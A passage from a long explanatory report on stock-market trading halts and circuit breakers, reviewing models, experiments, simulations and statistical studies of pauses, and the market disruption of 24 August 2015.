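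The model closes the market for the rest of the day, which resembles a Level 3 halt much more than the 15-minute halts at 7 and 13 percent. A trader who believes the stock will lose 2 percent a day expects it to lose less than 0.1 percent over 15 minutes. If the model's logic carries over to short halts, disagreement about returns would barely move the price before a Level 1 halt. A trader who expects a chaotic reopening has far more to fear, but the model leaves out reopenings.

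The design of the trigger may also matter. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another mathematical model, the possibility of a halt again draws the price towards the trigger, but the effect is weaker when the halt depends on volatility instead of a particular price. The LULD bands fall between these two types of trigger because they move with the stock, whereas a trader watching the S&P 500 always knows exactly how far away the 7 percent level is.

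### What people did in a laboratory market

Models can show how a magnet effect could arise, but not whether people behave that way. In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) ran nine small markets with eight traders each, almost all of them master's students at Georgia Tech. The students traded certificates that paid three dividends averaging $5 each, so a new certificate was worth $15 on average. Each dividend period allowed three minutes of trading. Before the second dividend, two traders privately learned more about what the remaining certificates would pay. Traders kept a tenth of their profits and left with about $30 on average.

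Three of the markets had no halts. In three others, a halt ended trading for the rest of the period. In the last three, a halt stopped trading for 30 seconds, but no halt could begin in the final minute. In the first period, if someone traded between 5 and 10 percent away from $15, an experimenter drew a card from a deck in which half the cards halted trading. If the trade was 10 percent or more away, nine cards in ten halted trading. The draw made halts uncertain because a real market-wide halt depends on an index, which moves only approximately with any one stock.

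Markets with closures were open for an average of 88 seconds out of 180, and markets with temporary halts for 160. For each second the market was open, the students traded more when they faced a closure than in the other two settings. Subrahmanyam predicted this haste, but the students showed it only when a halt would end trading for the period. The 30-second halts did not speed up trading, even though each took up a sixth of a period, compared with about 4 percent of a US trading day for a 15-minute halt.

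The rush did not push prices further from what the certificates were worth. The pricing error was about the same in all three settings, and trading profits did not differ either. Private information doubled the error in the periods when some traders had it. The results therefore don't support the idea that halts destabilise prices or the idea that halts improve them. If buyers came back during the 30-second pauses, as Greenwald and Stein would expect, they brought prices no closer to the certificates' value.

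With only three markets of each kind, Ackert and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. The students also could not sell short and had no lenders demanding repayment, so the experiment left out some of what makes real halts frightening. In the Chen model, borrowing drives the magnet effect. But the experiment compared markets that differed only in the halt rule, which records from real exchanges almost never allow.

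In an earlier experiment by Coursey and Dyl (1990), which Ackert and colleagues describe, prices adjusted most efficiently when nothing restricted trading, and suspending trading did more damage than limiting prices. Traders in that experiment mostly wanted to rebalance their holdings. Neither experiment included a mistaken order.

### A simulated trading error

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates a market with erroneous orders. In it, 1,000 software agents take turns to order one share of a stock worth 10,000. Each agent forms its expectations from the stock's value, the recent trend and random noise. For 30,000 of the 150,000 steps, every order has a 15 percent chance of turning into a sale at the best available bid, which produces roughly 4,500 mistaken sales. Once the price has fallen far enough, agents also start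 placing stop-loss orders, and they stop only after taking time to work out that the stock is still worth 10,000.

With no rule in place, the price fell by about 20 percent. It kept falling for about 12,000 steps after the errors ended, because the stop-loss orders continued. Mizuta and Yagi then tested a halt, which temporarily blocks all new orders and cancellations, and a price limit, which moves any order outside a set range to the edge of that range. Both rules depend on how far the price has moved over a given number of steps. The table gives the average fall, in price points, over 100 runs for three of the 35 settings they tested.

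| Limit on the price move | Fall with a price limit | Fall with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points in 2,000 steps | 302 | 207 |
| 100 points in 10,000 steps | 315 | 315 |
| 500 points in 5,000 steps | 2,053 | 2,038 |

The last setting made almost no difference because it required a move of 500 points in 5,000 steps, or 0.1 points a step, and the price was falling at only about 0.05. The LULD bands miss slow declines for the same reason. Whether the halt started before the harm was done depended mainly on how fast the price fell compared with the speed needed to trigger the halt.

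The halt did better than the price limit when the limit moved down faster than old orders expired. Sell orders piled up at the edge of the range, and more piled up as the range moved lower. These unsold shares stopped the price from recovering. When the simulation cancelled orders outside the range instead of moving them to its edge, the fall in the first row of the table shrank from 302 to about 210, close to the result with a halt. US exchanges use both methods at the LULD bands, so the choice could affect how easily a stock recovers without a pause. But Mizuta and Yagi think that real investors would respond to cancellations by placing their orders exactly at the limit, so unsold shares would pile up there again.

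The simulation's conclusion applies only to erroneous orders in a single stock, and falls with other causes may turn out differently. Its agents never anticipate a halt, so it cannot produce a magnet effect. The stock's true value never changes, so every fall is a mistake that any delay helps to correct.

The simulation also assumes that the fault will end on its own. The errors stop at step 60,000 whatever happens, and the clock keeps running during a halt. A halt therefore works by using up time until the errors stop. It prevents the mistaken sales that would have occurred in that time, and the agents finish reassessing the stock's value while trading is paused.

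If trading had paused for five minutes in 2012, Knight's software would have started trading again at the reopening unless somebody had found the bad server. In all of these models and experiments, traders revise their prices or change their minds, but nobody looks for a faulty program or switches one off. This work is only indirect evidence about human correction, because it shows what the rest of the market may do while somebody tries to fix the fault. A laboratory could study the repair directly by planting a bug in one trader's program and measuring how long the trader takes to find it, with and without a pause.

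## Statistical studies of single-stock pauses

Exchange records show how prices and orders changed around thousands of pauses. Economists have used these records to measure whether a stock trades more calmly after a pause, which helps in judging whether trading restarted safely. They have also measured what traders do during pauses, which helps in judging whether people use the time. The records do not include traders' reasons for withdrawing orders, so researchers cannot tell whether an order was withdrawn because someone repaired a program or because a trader changed her mind.

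A fair comparison is hard to find because a pause begins when a price is already moving violently. Paused stocks will therefore tend to be more volatile afterwards than other stocks, whatever the pause does, so comparing the two groups will probably make pauses look harmful. Violent moves also usually subside anyway, so comparing the same stocks before and after a pause will probably make pauses look helpful. The better studies compare paused stocks with stocks that were in nearly the same situation but did not pause.

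### Price bands and cancelled trades

The LULD bands are meant to prevent mistaken trades. The single-stock circuit breaker, which they replaced in 2013, paused a stock only after a trade had moved the price 10 percent within five minutes, so one mistaken trade could halt a stock, and some did. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017), by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty, compares the two rules by counting pauses and cancelled trades.

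Researchers found no overall reduction in cancelled trades under the bands. The number fell in the summer of 2013, when the bands covered only the larger Tier 1 securities. But it also fell in Tier 2, which had no bands yet, so something else probably contributed. A year later, when the bands covered every stock, cancelled trades were more common than under the old rule. The trading database records that an exchange cancelled a trade but not whether the trade was a mistake, so the total could hide a drop in mistaken trades. Even so, the evidence that the bands act before harm is done is weaker than their design suggests.

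The bands reduced the number of pauses in Tier 1 and increased it in Tier 2. In the summer of 2014, Tier 2 securities averaged 0.004 pauses a day each, about 40 times the Tier 1 average of 0.0001, even though Tier 2 bands are generally twice as wide. Thin trading explains much of the difference, but part of it came from how the first reference price was set. If a stock had no opening trade, that price was the midpoint of the opening quotes, which could be unrealistic for a thinly traded stock. The exchanges changed the rule in 2016.

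After a pause, prices went back inside the bands that applied before it. Moise and Flaherty take this as a sign that a temporary shortage of orders causes some pauses, since a price that falls on real news should stay down. In those cases, correcting the failure only requires buyers to return.

### Nasdaq before and after the rules

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compares single-stock pauses on Nasdaq with similar price moves from before such pauses existed. Nasdaq paused stocks 1,513 times between June 2010 and June 2014, and the study kept the 195 pauses, in 166 stocks, that had steady trading on either side and no other pause soon afterwards. The comparison group is 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010, about nine for each pause, when the same stocks moved more than 5 percent in five minutes in the same direction.

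Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. As a made-up example, suppose a stock's volatility was 20 percent an hour before a pause and 80 percent after it. In the matching episode from 2009, it went from 30 to 60 percent. The estimated effect of the pause is

(80 − 20) − (60 − 30) = 30 percentage points.

The subtraction removes the part of the rise that a violent price move would have caused anyway, provided the two episodes were otherwise alike.

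After trading resumed, volatility was about twice as high as in the matching episodes and stayed high for about 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20 percent wider for the next hour. On this evidence, the pauses made trading after the restart more volatile and more expensive for anyone who had to trade.

The differences began well before the pauses did. Volatility was already higher during the half hour before a pause, and spreads were about 10 percent wider some 45 minutes before. Hautsch and Horvath attribute this to the magnet effect, which is plausible for the last few minutes, but traders can hardly rush to beat a halt 45 minutes before a sudden price move. The paused stocks may have been having a worse day than their counterparts in 2009. Some of the matching episodes may also have been milder, because a 5 percent move was enough to qualify, while the pause rule in force until 2013 required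 10 percent. Either problem would make the pauses look more harmful than they were.

The study also finds that pauses have the benefit of speeding up price discovery, the process by which a market settles on a price that reflects what people know. No trades take place during a pause, so Hautsch and Horvath calculated the price implied by the waiting orders. They then found the first price after the pause that held for at least ten minutes without a trend. They estimated the ratio of the whole move, from the start of the pause to that stable price, to the move so far. A ratio of 1 means that the price has reached its stable level, and a ratio above 1 means that it still has further to move.

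After sharp rises without a pause, the ratio was 1.17 after 30 seconds and still 1.06 after three and a half minutes. With a pause, it was 1.74 after 30 seconds but 1.00 after one minute. After sharp falls, the ratio was statistically indistinguishable from 1 at every point, with or without a pause, so pauses sped its return to 1 only after rises. The calculation excludes 37 of the 195 pauses because no stable price appeared within an hour.

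### Fixed thresholds in Tokyo

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found the opposite after pauses in Japan. They contrast their results with the 2019 journal version of the Nasdaq study, which reports the same trade-off between better price discovery and worse trading conditions.

On the Tokyo Stock Exchange, most pauses delay a stock's opening. The exchange collects orders before 9 a.m. and works out the price that would match them. If that price is too far from the previous close, the stock does not open. Traders can keep entering and cancelling orders, and the exchange widens the permitted range every three minutes until the matching price falls inside it. On 13 March 2020, Toyota's previous close was 6,309 yen and the matching price at 9 a.m. was 5,850 yen. The stock opened nine minutes late, at 5,926 yen. The study's sample of the 500 most valuable companies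 had 77,528 delayed openings between January 2014 and March 2021, about 9 percent of stock-days. The median delay was three minutes.

The exchange sets its thresholds in yen, so the percentage move that pauses a stock depends on its share price. A stock that closed at 1,000 yen can open up to 30 yen away without a pause, a move of 3 percent. The limit is also 30 yen for a stock that closed at 1,499 yen, but that is only 2 percent. At 1,500 yen the limit rises to 40 yen, or 2.7 percent. If overnight news lowers the value of all three stocks by 2.5 percent, only the 1,499-yen stock pauses, for a reason unrelated to the company. Kasahara and Yamada use these accidental differences as a natural experiment, comparing stocks that happened to have tight thresholds with stocks that happened to have loose ones.

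Each extra percentage point between a stock's previous close and its threshold lowered the chance of a pause by 8.3 percentage points. It also raised the logarithm of volatility in the first 30 minutes of trading by 0.031, or about 3 percent. If the threshold affects volatility only through pauses, the effect of a pause is the second number divided by the first:

0.031 ÷ (−0.083) ≈ −0.37.

A change of −0.37 in the logarithm means that volatility is about 31 percent lower. A simple comparison of paused and unpaused stocks in the same data would have shown volatility about 17 percent higher after a pause, because pauses tend to occur on days with big news. Spreads averaged 17.1 hundredths of a percentage point and were 7.6 hundredths narrower after a pause. The reduction in volatility shrank with time but was still around 10 percent an hour and a half after the opening.

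This estimate describes stocks that paused only because their threshold happened to be tight, typically after overnight moves of 1.5 to 3 percent. It may not hold for a stock that has just lost 10 percent in a minute. Some of the reduction in volatility could also come from the later opening, because volatility is usually highest early in the morning and a stock that opens at 9:03 misses the first three minutes. But a three-minute delay cannot easily explain an effect that lasts for an hour and a half.

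Both studies leave out some of the worst restarts. Kasahara and Yamada dropped days on which a stock paused again within the half hour they measured, and Hautsch and Horvath dropped pauses that were followed by another less than two hours later. Neither study therefore counts it as evidence against pauses when a stock reopens and is immediately halted again, as happened to many stocks on 24 August 2015.

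In Tokyo, pauses helped least when they were most needed. The regression results imply that pauses cut volatility by about 37 percent when the stock had risen overnight and by 24 percent when it had fallen. On the 10 percent of days with the largest market-wide overnight moves, the reduction was about 16 percent, compared with 39 percent on other days. Kasahara and Yamada suspect that traders hesitate to buy during a general decline because they fear "catching a falling knife", which would weaken the effect of pauses because they work by attracting buyers.

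### Why the studies disagree

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, examined 8,896 halts in 3,360 instruments between April and December 2016. Volatility was lower after a halt, as in Tokyo, but spreads were wider, as on Nasdaq. EU exchanges generally switch a halted stock to an auction that ends at a random moment. Only about half of the venues in the study publish the thresholds that trigger halts. The study treats all halts alike because it lacked data on how the rules differ between venues.

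| Study | Pauses | Volatility afterwards | Spreads afterwards | Price discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath | 195 on Nasdaq, 2010–2014 | Higher | Wider | Faster after rises |
| Kasahara and Yamada | 77,528 delayed openings in Tokyo, 2014–2021 | Lower | Narrower | No detectable change by the opening |
| Guillaumie and colleagues | 8,896 on EU venues, 2016 | Lower | Wider | No worse |

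The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies measure different effects. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that has none, so their estimate includes any harm that traders do by anticipating a pause. In Tokyo, every stock in the comparison was subject to the rule, so any harm from anticipation would affect paused and unpaused stocks alike and largely cancel out. Both results could therefore be right, because a pause may calm a stock once the pause has begun, even if the rule unsettles trading beforehand. Kasahara and Yamada found no magnet effect, but the pauses they studied came at the opening, when nobody could rush to trade first because the market was still closed.

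The timing may also matter because a delayed opening extends an auction that was already under way, whereas an LULD pause interrupts continuous trading and forces programs to switch to an auction in the middle of the day. A Tokyo pause also ends as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, while a US pause lasts at least five minutes, even if buyers return within seconds.

Kasahara and Yamada suggest that the type of stock contributes to the difference, since LULD pauses mostly affect small, thinly traded companies. This explanation seems weaker, because Hautsch and Horvath required steady trading around each pause and report that their final sample leans slightly towards large companies. Pauses in Tokyo also reduced volatility more in stocks with low turnover, so a sample full of thinly traded stocks should have shown a larger benefit instead of harm.

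Kasahara and Yamada acknowledge that neither study can separate the effect of the method from that of the market. A useful next step would be to study Tokyo's pauses during continuous trading, because the exchange's data contain more than 10,000 of them and they resemble what happens on Nasdaq more closely than delayed openings do.

The European data also show that a halt on one venue can reduce trading on others. Many European stocks trade on several venues, and when the main one halts a stock, the others may keep trading it, as they did when the NYSE slowed down in 2010. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the other venues fell drastically during a halt on the main one because investors waited for its auction price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. The halt's effect extends further than the rule requires, at least within one stock, but anyone who tries to sell on a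 venue still open finds very few buyers.

### What traders do during a pause

The Tokyo records contain every order, with its price, direction and time to the millisecond. On average, about 14 percent of the initial price move had reversed by the time a paused stock opened, with 12 percent reversed after falls and 16 percent after rises. Toyota's price recovered 76 of the 459 yen it had lost, or about 17 percent.

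Kasahara and Yamada sorted the orders to find what caused the reversal. Market orders, which accept any price, mostly went in the same direction as the move. Limit orders mostly went the other way, and there were enough of them to outweigh the market orders. Traders who opposed the move also tended to offer better prices than the one at which orders would currently match. In a falling stock, for example, they bid above that price. Some traders who had been driving the move cancelled their orders, but new orders from the other side contributed more to the reversal.

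Nasdaq's order books also refilled during pauses, mainly with orders against the price move. Traders cancelled about 70 percent of the limit orders that arrived during a pause, compared with more than 80 percent in normal times. Between 30 and 50 percent of the new orders disappeared before trading resumed, so at least half were still there at the reopening. This suggests that most of them were genuine offers to trade and not attempts to test the market.

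This is good evidence that someone uses the time, but it does not establish whether a person or a program does. The researchers infer from the direction and price of the orders that they come from liquidity providers, traders who supply the other side of the market. Kasahara and Yamada could not identify fast trading firms because their data do not show which server sent each order. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that better-informed investors placed the opposing orders, but say that they cannot confirm it. A program that buys whenever a price falls far enough would produce the same orders in the data as a fund manager who has looked at the news and decided that the fall is overdone.

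Mistaken orders are just as hard to identify. If a broker's staff noticed a faulty program during a pause and cancelled its orders, the cancellations would look the same as a nervous seller's. Moise and Flaherty cite Corwin and Lipson (2000), who found that traders cancelled most of the orders they had placed before a trading halt. Some of those cancellations may have corrected errors, but nobody has measured how many.

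The best length for a pause depends on what people need to do during it. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that exchanges could shorten pauses, because orders settle on a price quickly and the uncertainty during a pause may add to the turbulence afterwards. However, evidence from older halts supports longer pauses. Moise and Flaherty report that Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) compared two ways in which Nasdaq reopened stocks after regulatory halts in 1997 and 1998. Some stocks reopened after a five-minute quotation period, in which traders could post prices but not trade, and others reopened the next morning after a 90-minute quotation period. Volatility and trading costs were higher after the shorter periods.

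The two findings may be compatible. Exchanges usually call a regulatory halt because of company news, which people have to read and discuss, while an automatic pause may only need to attract a few buyers to a stock that has run out of them. The comparison of five and 90 minutes is also imperfect, because investors given 90 minutes had the whole evening as well, and stocks that stayed closed overnight may have differed from those that reopened the same day. Still, it is the closest these studies come to evidence that giving people more time makes a restart safer. Finding a software fault is more like reading company news than placing a bid, so a pause long enough to refill an order book may be much too short to repair the fault.

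### Five seconds in the futures market

The shortest pause in the 2010 crash seems to have been followed by the quickest recovery. A program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts started at 2:32 p.m. According to the regulators' final report, the futures price fell by more than 5 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:27. In the last 15 seconds or so, fast traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Bids in the order book had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

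At 2:45:28, CME's Stop Logic safeguard automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. It triggers when stop-loss orders could set one another off and move the price too far. The report found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 then rose too.

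The five-second pause gave the order book time to refill, since programs could replace their bids and traders who already thought the price was absurd could submit orders. It was far too short for people to find out who was selling and why, and so understand the failure.

No one stopped the selling program that had caused the fall, and it kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising fast. The pause may have slowed it a little, because it sold 9 percent of the previous minute's volume and the pause left five seconds of that minute without trades. The price recovered because enough buyers returned to absorb what the program still had to sell. They could do this because the program had a fixed amount to sell, unlike Knight's software in 2012.

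A single episode also cannot show that the pause caused the recovery. Stop Logic acts when a price is falling exceptionally fast, which is also when bargain hunters are most likely to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened in the same minute without the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, and this fits the evidence from Tokyo that a pause attracts orders against the price move, but one episode is much weaker evidence than a comparison of thousands of pauses.

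The benefit was also limited to the futures market. The Dow reached its low at about 2:47 p.m., more than a minute after futures trading had resumed. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., according to Moise and Flaherty. The five-second pause did not apply to any of the securities in those trades.

The trading firms' own controls gave people time to think in the stock market that afternoon. According to the regulators' report, many firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before starting again. Some firms then quoted wider spreads, others offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Each decision may have been sensible for the firm that made it. But the rest of the market was still trading, so customers' sell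 orders kept arriving after the firms had withdrawn their bids, and some were filled at a penny a share.

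## August 24, 2015, and later failures of single-stock pauses

The single-stock rules written after 2010 had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Share prices had fallen across Asia, and US investors rushed to sell when the US market opened. The LULD plan led to 1,278 trading pauses that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products (ETPs) and 220 were in other securities. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* wrongly attributes all 1,278 to the ETPs.

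On 24 August many funds reopened and soon paused again, so the day is good evidence on whether trading restarts safely. The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies left out such repeated pauses. The day also helps show how far the effects of a pause spread, because a fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds.

### A bad opening

S&P 500 futures had fallen 5 percent by 9:25 a.m., the most that CME then allowed before the stock market opened, and trading in them stopped until 9:30. Nadex, a small derivatives exchange, halted some of its index contracts for about an hour because the underlying markets had reached their limits, according to its notice (Nadex 2015).

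*Equity Market Volatility*, an SEC staff research note from December 2015 whose summary Hedge Fund Alpha reposted, gives the fullest account of what followed. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Many individual shares fell much further, with more than 20 percent of S&P 500 companies and more than 40 percent of Nasdaq-100 companies hitting lows at least 10 percent below Friday's close in the first 15 minutes.

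Investors sent far more orders to sell at any price than usual, while market makers offered to buy much less. In the NYSE report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found that market orders in the first half hour accounted for 6.5 times as many shares on the NYSE as on an average day in July, and 7.7 times as many ETP shares on its sister exchange NYSE Arca. Many of these orders probably began as stop-loss orders. SEC staff found that the number of shares on offer near the best prices was more than 90 percent below normal in ETPs, and more than 70 percent below normal in the largest companies.

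Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after they opened, but only one of the six paused. The price bands were based on each stock's opening price, so they did not account for overnight losses. They were also twice as wide as usual until 9:45. A stock that opened 11 percent down could fall another 10 percent, to almost 20 percent below Friday's close, before it reached its band.

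Computers open every stock on Nasdaq and NYSE Arca at 9:30. On the NYSE, human designated market makers help set opening prices, particularly on volatile days. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it lists, and by 9:45 it had opened 86 percent. The delayed openings in Tokyo suggest that taking more time over an opening can be useful, but in New York other exchanges were already trading the same shares. A stock that had not yet opened on its listing exchange had no price bands until it got its first reference price, after five minutes of trading elsewhere.

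The late openings also distorted the trigger for the market-wide circuit breaker. S&P Dow Jones Indices generally uses only trades on each stock's listing exchange, so it valued unopened NYSE stocks at Friday's close. If every stock in the index has fallen 8 percent but stocks that make up 40 percent of the index have not opened, the published index is down only 4.8 percent. On 24 August, the shares in SPY were at one point down 8 percent, measured by trades on all exchanges. Because the published index contained old prices, it never fell more than 5.2 percent and did not reach the 7 percent that would have halted the market. A 15-minute halt may not have helped, since SPY recovered within minutes.

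### One fund, ten pauses

Nadig (2015), in *Understanding ETF "Flash Crashes"*, followed the trades in RSP, a fund that holds the companies in the S&P 500 in equal amounts. The fund opened normally at $72.52, in an auction of about 70,000 shares. For about the next 20 seconds, the best bid was $59.22 and the best offer was between $65 and $75. About 100,000 shares changed hands at prices from $74 down to $65, where a band 10 percent below the opening price would be. Trading paused at 9:30:28.

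Over the next hour, RSP paused ten times, four times while falling and six times while rising. It was open for 2 minutes and 29 seconds in all, in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds. A limit state itself lasts 15 seconds, so the price must have reached a band almost as soon as trading resumed each time.

RSP fell below $50 at its lowest, although the stocks it held were never worth less than $71 per fund share. After each pause, the fund got new bands around a lower price, so the bands slowed the fall without stopping it. Four successive falls of 10 percent would take a price of $72.52 to $47.58.

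Each pause on the way down gave buyers at least five minutes to notice that the fund was worth far more than its price, but almost none had placed bids when trading resumed. For much of the hour, the best bids added up to less than 100 shares, while sellers were offering tens of thousands. Unlike the order books in the Nasdaq and Tokyo studies, which refilled during pauses, RSP's did not refill until its price had already turned.

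Nadig suspects that faulty trading programs did much of the selling, along with stop-loss orders. A third of the trades during the hour were for fewer than 100 shares, many for a single share, and about half used an order type that fast trading firms favour for its speed. He calls his interpretation "voodoo tea-leaf reading". If he is right, the firms running those programs had nearly an hour to find the fault, but the trading records do not show whether any of them did.

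### How the pauses delayed the recovery

Once RSP's price began to recover, many buyers arrived, and the pauses interrupted them. This was the general pattern. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the fund company BlackRock, reports 773 pauses that began at an upper band and 505 at a lower one. About 60 percent of the pauses therefore held back rising prices, mostly as they recovered from unjustified lows.

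The auction collars on NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for ETPs, made the delay worse. They kept the reopening price within 5 percent of the last sale on any exchange for prices up to $25, within 2 percent for prices between $25 and $50, and within 1 percent for prices above $50.

Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $71 pauses after a last sale at $49. The fund cannot reopen above $49.98. With a 5 percent band, buyers can then push the price only to $52.48 before the next pause begins, and the auction after that pause cannot go above $53.00. At this rate, the fund pauses six times on the way up and gets back to $71 only in its seventh auction, at least half an hour after the first auction. RSP also paused six times while rising, though its exact path was probably different.

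Collars protect investors from a typing error or a brief shortage of orders on one side, but they rely on the last sale being a sensible benchmark. On 24 August the last sale price was often wrong. SEC staff concluded that the collars had restricted how quickly funds could rebound, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. NYSE Arca itself later described the collars as "too narrow".

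### Why funds lost touch with the shares they held

An ETP's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because trading firms can profit from any gap. If a fund trades at $50 and its holdings are worth $71, a market maker can buy the fund and sell the holdings short. Large firms called authorised participants can then return fund shares to the issuer in exchange for the underlying shares and use those to close the short position. The firm earns $21 a share with very little risk if it can trade the fund and the holdings at about the same time.

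On 24 August firms often could not arbitrage between a fund and its holdings, because a pause in the fund prevented them from buying it, and a pause or late opening in the holdings prevented them from selling those. Short-selling restrictions applied to more than 2,000 securities, including 108 companies that made up over 37 percent of the S&P 500's value. Under these restrictions, a firm can generally sell a share short only at a price above the best bid, so it has to wait for a buyer to come up to its price. Futures, the usual substitute for selling the shares, had reached limits of their own. In a speech reported in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD*, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that if trading in the underlying shares becomes disorderly, the arbitrage can break down and a fund can trade far from its implied value.

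Market makers told the NYSE's consultants that they would have preferred to buy more that morning. Besides the difficulty of hedging, they cited their own automatic risk limits, the fear of a market-wide halt and the fear that exchanges would cancel some trades unpredictably. If a firm bought a fund at $50 and sold the fund's holdings short, a cancelled purchase would leave it with a short position in a rising market and no fund shares to offset it. Market-wide halts and trade cancellations, both meant to protect investors, therefore discouraged the people who could have stopped the fall, before either had been used.

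WisdomTree, a fund company, says in *ETFs* (2016) that repeated pauses made US funds hard to value. It adds that a fund of Japanese shares traded in an orderly way even though the Tokyo market was closed. Market makers in that fund were used to estimating its value at such times. For US shares, they normally rely on live prices, which disappeared without warning. The Japanese fund may also have avoided disruption because fewer people were trying to sell it.

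Pauses and late openings cannot be the whole explanation. QQQ tracks the Nasdaq-100, whose members all opened on time, yet it traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. The NYSE report uses this to argue that the exchange's slow openings were "at most, a secondary factor". The NYSE had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the example does support it, because it shows that a fund's price could diverge from the value of its holdings without late openings. Late openings may still have affected other funds.

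Three funds that tracked the same index also behaved very differently. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), prepared by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, compared them. SPY and VOO stayed close to the price of S&P 500 futures, with spreads about six times wider than normal. BlackRock's IVV paused twice, and between the pauses its spread was more than 250 times its usual width. All three held the same shares, so something about trading in IVV itself must have made the difference.

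When IVV's options were open, their spreads were about the same as those on the other two funds, which suggests that options dealers still had a fair idea of what IVV was worth. But options exchanges stop trading a fund's options whenever the fund pauses, so each pause in IVV also removed one of the better sources of information about its value.

### Which funds paused

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined how the funds that paused differed from those that did not. Of the 1,569 US-listed exchange-traded funds (ETFs), 302 paused. (The figure of 327 ETPs also includes similar securities that are not funds.) Gerig and Murphy excluded leveraged funds and those that traded too rarely to compare with earlier days. This left 926, of which 231 paused. About four in five of those first paused before 9:45, even though the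 bands were then twice as wide as normal.

They ranked the funds by each characteristic and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter:

| Characteristic | Chance of a pause, top quarter against bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days | 21 times higher |
| Increase in trading volume in the first hour | 7 times higher |
| Shrinkage of the order book in the first minute | 5 times higher |
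| Daily turnover, as a share of all the fund's shares | 3 times lower |

Funds that track the broad US market are a convenient way to sell it quickly, which would explain the correlation. Among the larger and more actively traded funds, 51 percent of those holding US shares paused, compared with 7 percent of those holding foreign shares and 4 percent of bond and commodity funds. Correlation still predicted pauses after Gerig and Murphy allowed for volume and the shrinking order book, so it probably also reflects causes they did not measure. A fund's size, its usual trading volume in dollars, its past volatility and the normal depth of its order book did not consistently predict pauses.

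Their final regression combines the useful predictors into a score for each fund:

score = 0.08 + 0.27 × correlation + 0.0053 × volume increase + 0.0027 × order book shrinkage − 0.012 × turnover (in percent) − 0.12 if the fund is in Tier 2.

The three S&P 500 funds show how it works. All of them are in Tier 1 and had a correlation of 1.00.

| Fund | Turnover | Volume, multiple of normal | Order book, times thinner than normal | Score | Paused? |
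|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPY | 14.4% | 3.5 | 29.6 | 0.28 | No |
| VOO | 1.1% | 4.2 | 9.7 | 0.39 | No |
| IVV | 1.2% | 3.5 | 39.8 | 0.47 | Yes |

Trading in IVV surged no more than in the other two funds, but its order book was the thinnest relative to normal. SPY's order book had shrunk almost as much, but SPY had far higher turnover, which offsets the loss in the regression. Gerig and Murphy do not know why high turnover helps, but suggest that high-turnover funds may attract more liquidity or speculation in general.

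The score perfectly separates the 20 funds most closely correlated with the S&P 500 into the 13 that did not pause and the seven that did. This is less impressive than it sounds because the regression was fitted to data that included those 20 funds, and the closest scores on either side of the dividing line both round to 0.43. The score is supposed to be a probability, but one fund's is 1.30. Across all 926 funds, the regression explains only about a fifth of the variation in which ones paused.

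The regression is good evidence of which funds were vulnerable but weaker evidence of why, partly because of timing. The volume measure covers the whole first hour, but most of the first pauses came in the first 15 minutes. RSP's came within the first minute, the same minute in which Gerig and Murphy measured how far order books had shrunk. Pauses may therefore have caused some of the missing bids and extra volume, as well as resulting from them.

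### The case for the pauses

Nadig wrote that the pauses "did exactly what they were supposed to do". The ICI, the fund industry's trade association, also defended the pauses and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening procedures. About 80 percent of ETPs never paused. Cornerstone studied 462 ETFs with listed options and found that only one of the 48 with the highest volume paused. An investor who kept to the most heavily traded funds would probably have seen a sharp fall and a quick recovery, with no pause in trading.

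Exchanges also did not cancel trades on the scale of 2010, when they cancelled more than 20,000. Once a stock had price bands, the bands kept large orders from reaching one-cent bids. Without them, RSP could have fallen well below $50 in its first minute.

But the average across all ETPs doesn't show how badly some funds did. Cornerstone counted 90 paused ETFs in its sample. (The SEC's covering memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number with no pauses.) According to the memo, only 16 ETFs paused exactly once, while 50 paused more than four times and one paused 11 times. Most funds that paused therefore did so repeatedly. One pause and a good reopening auction should have been enough, since nothing was wrong with the companies the funds held.

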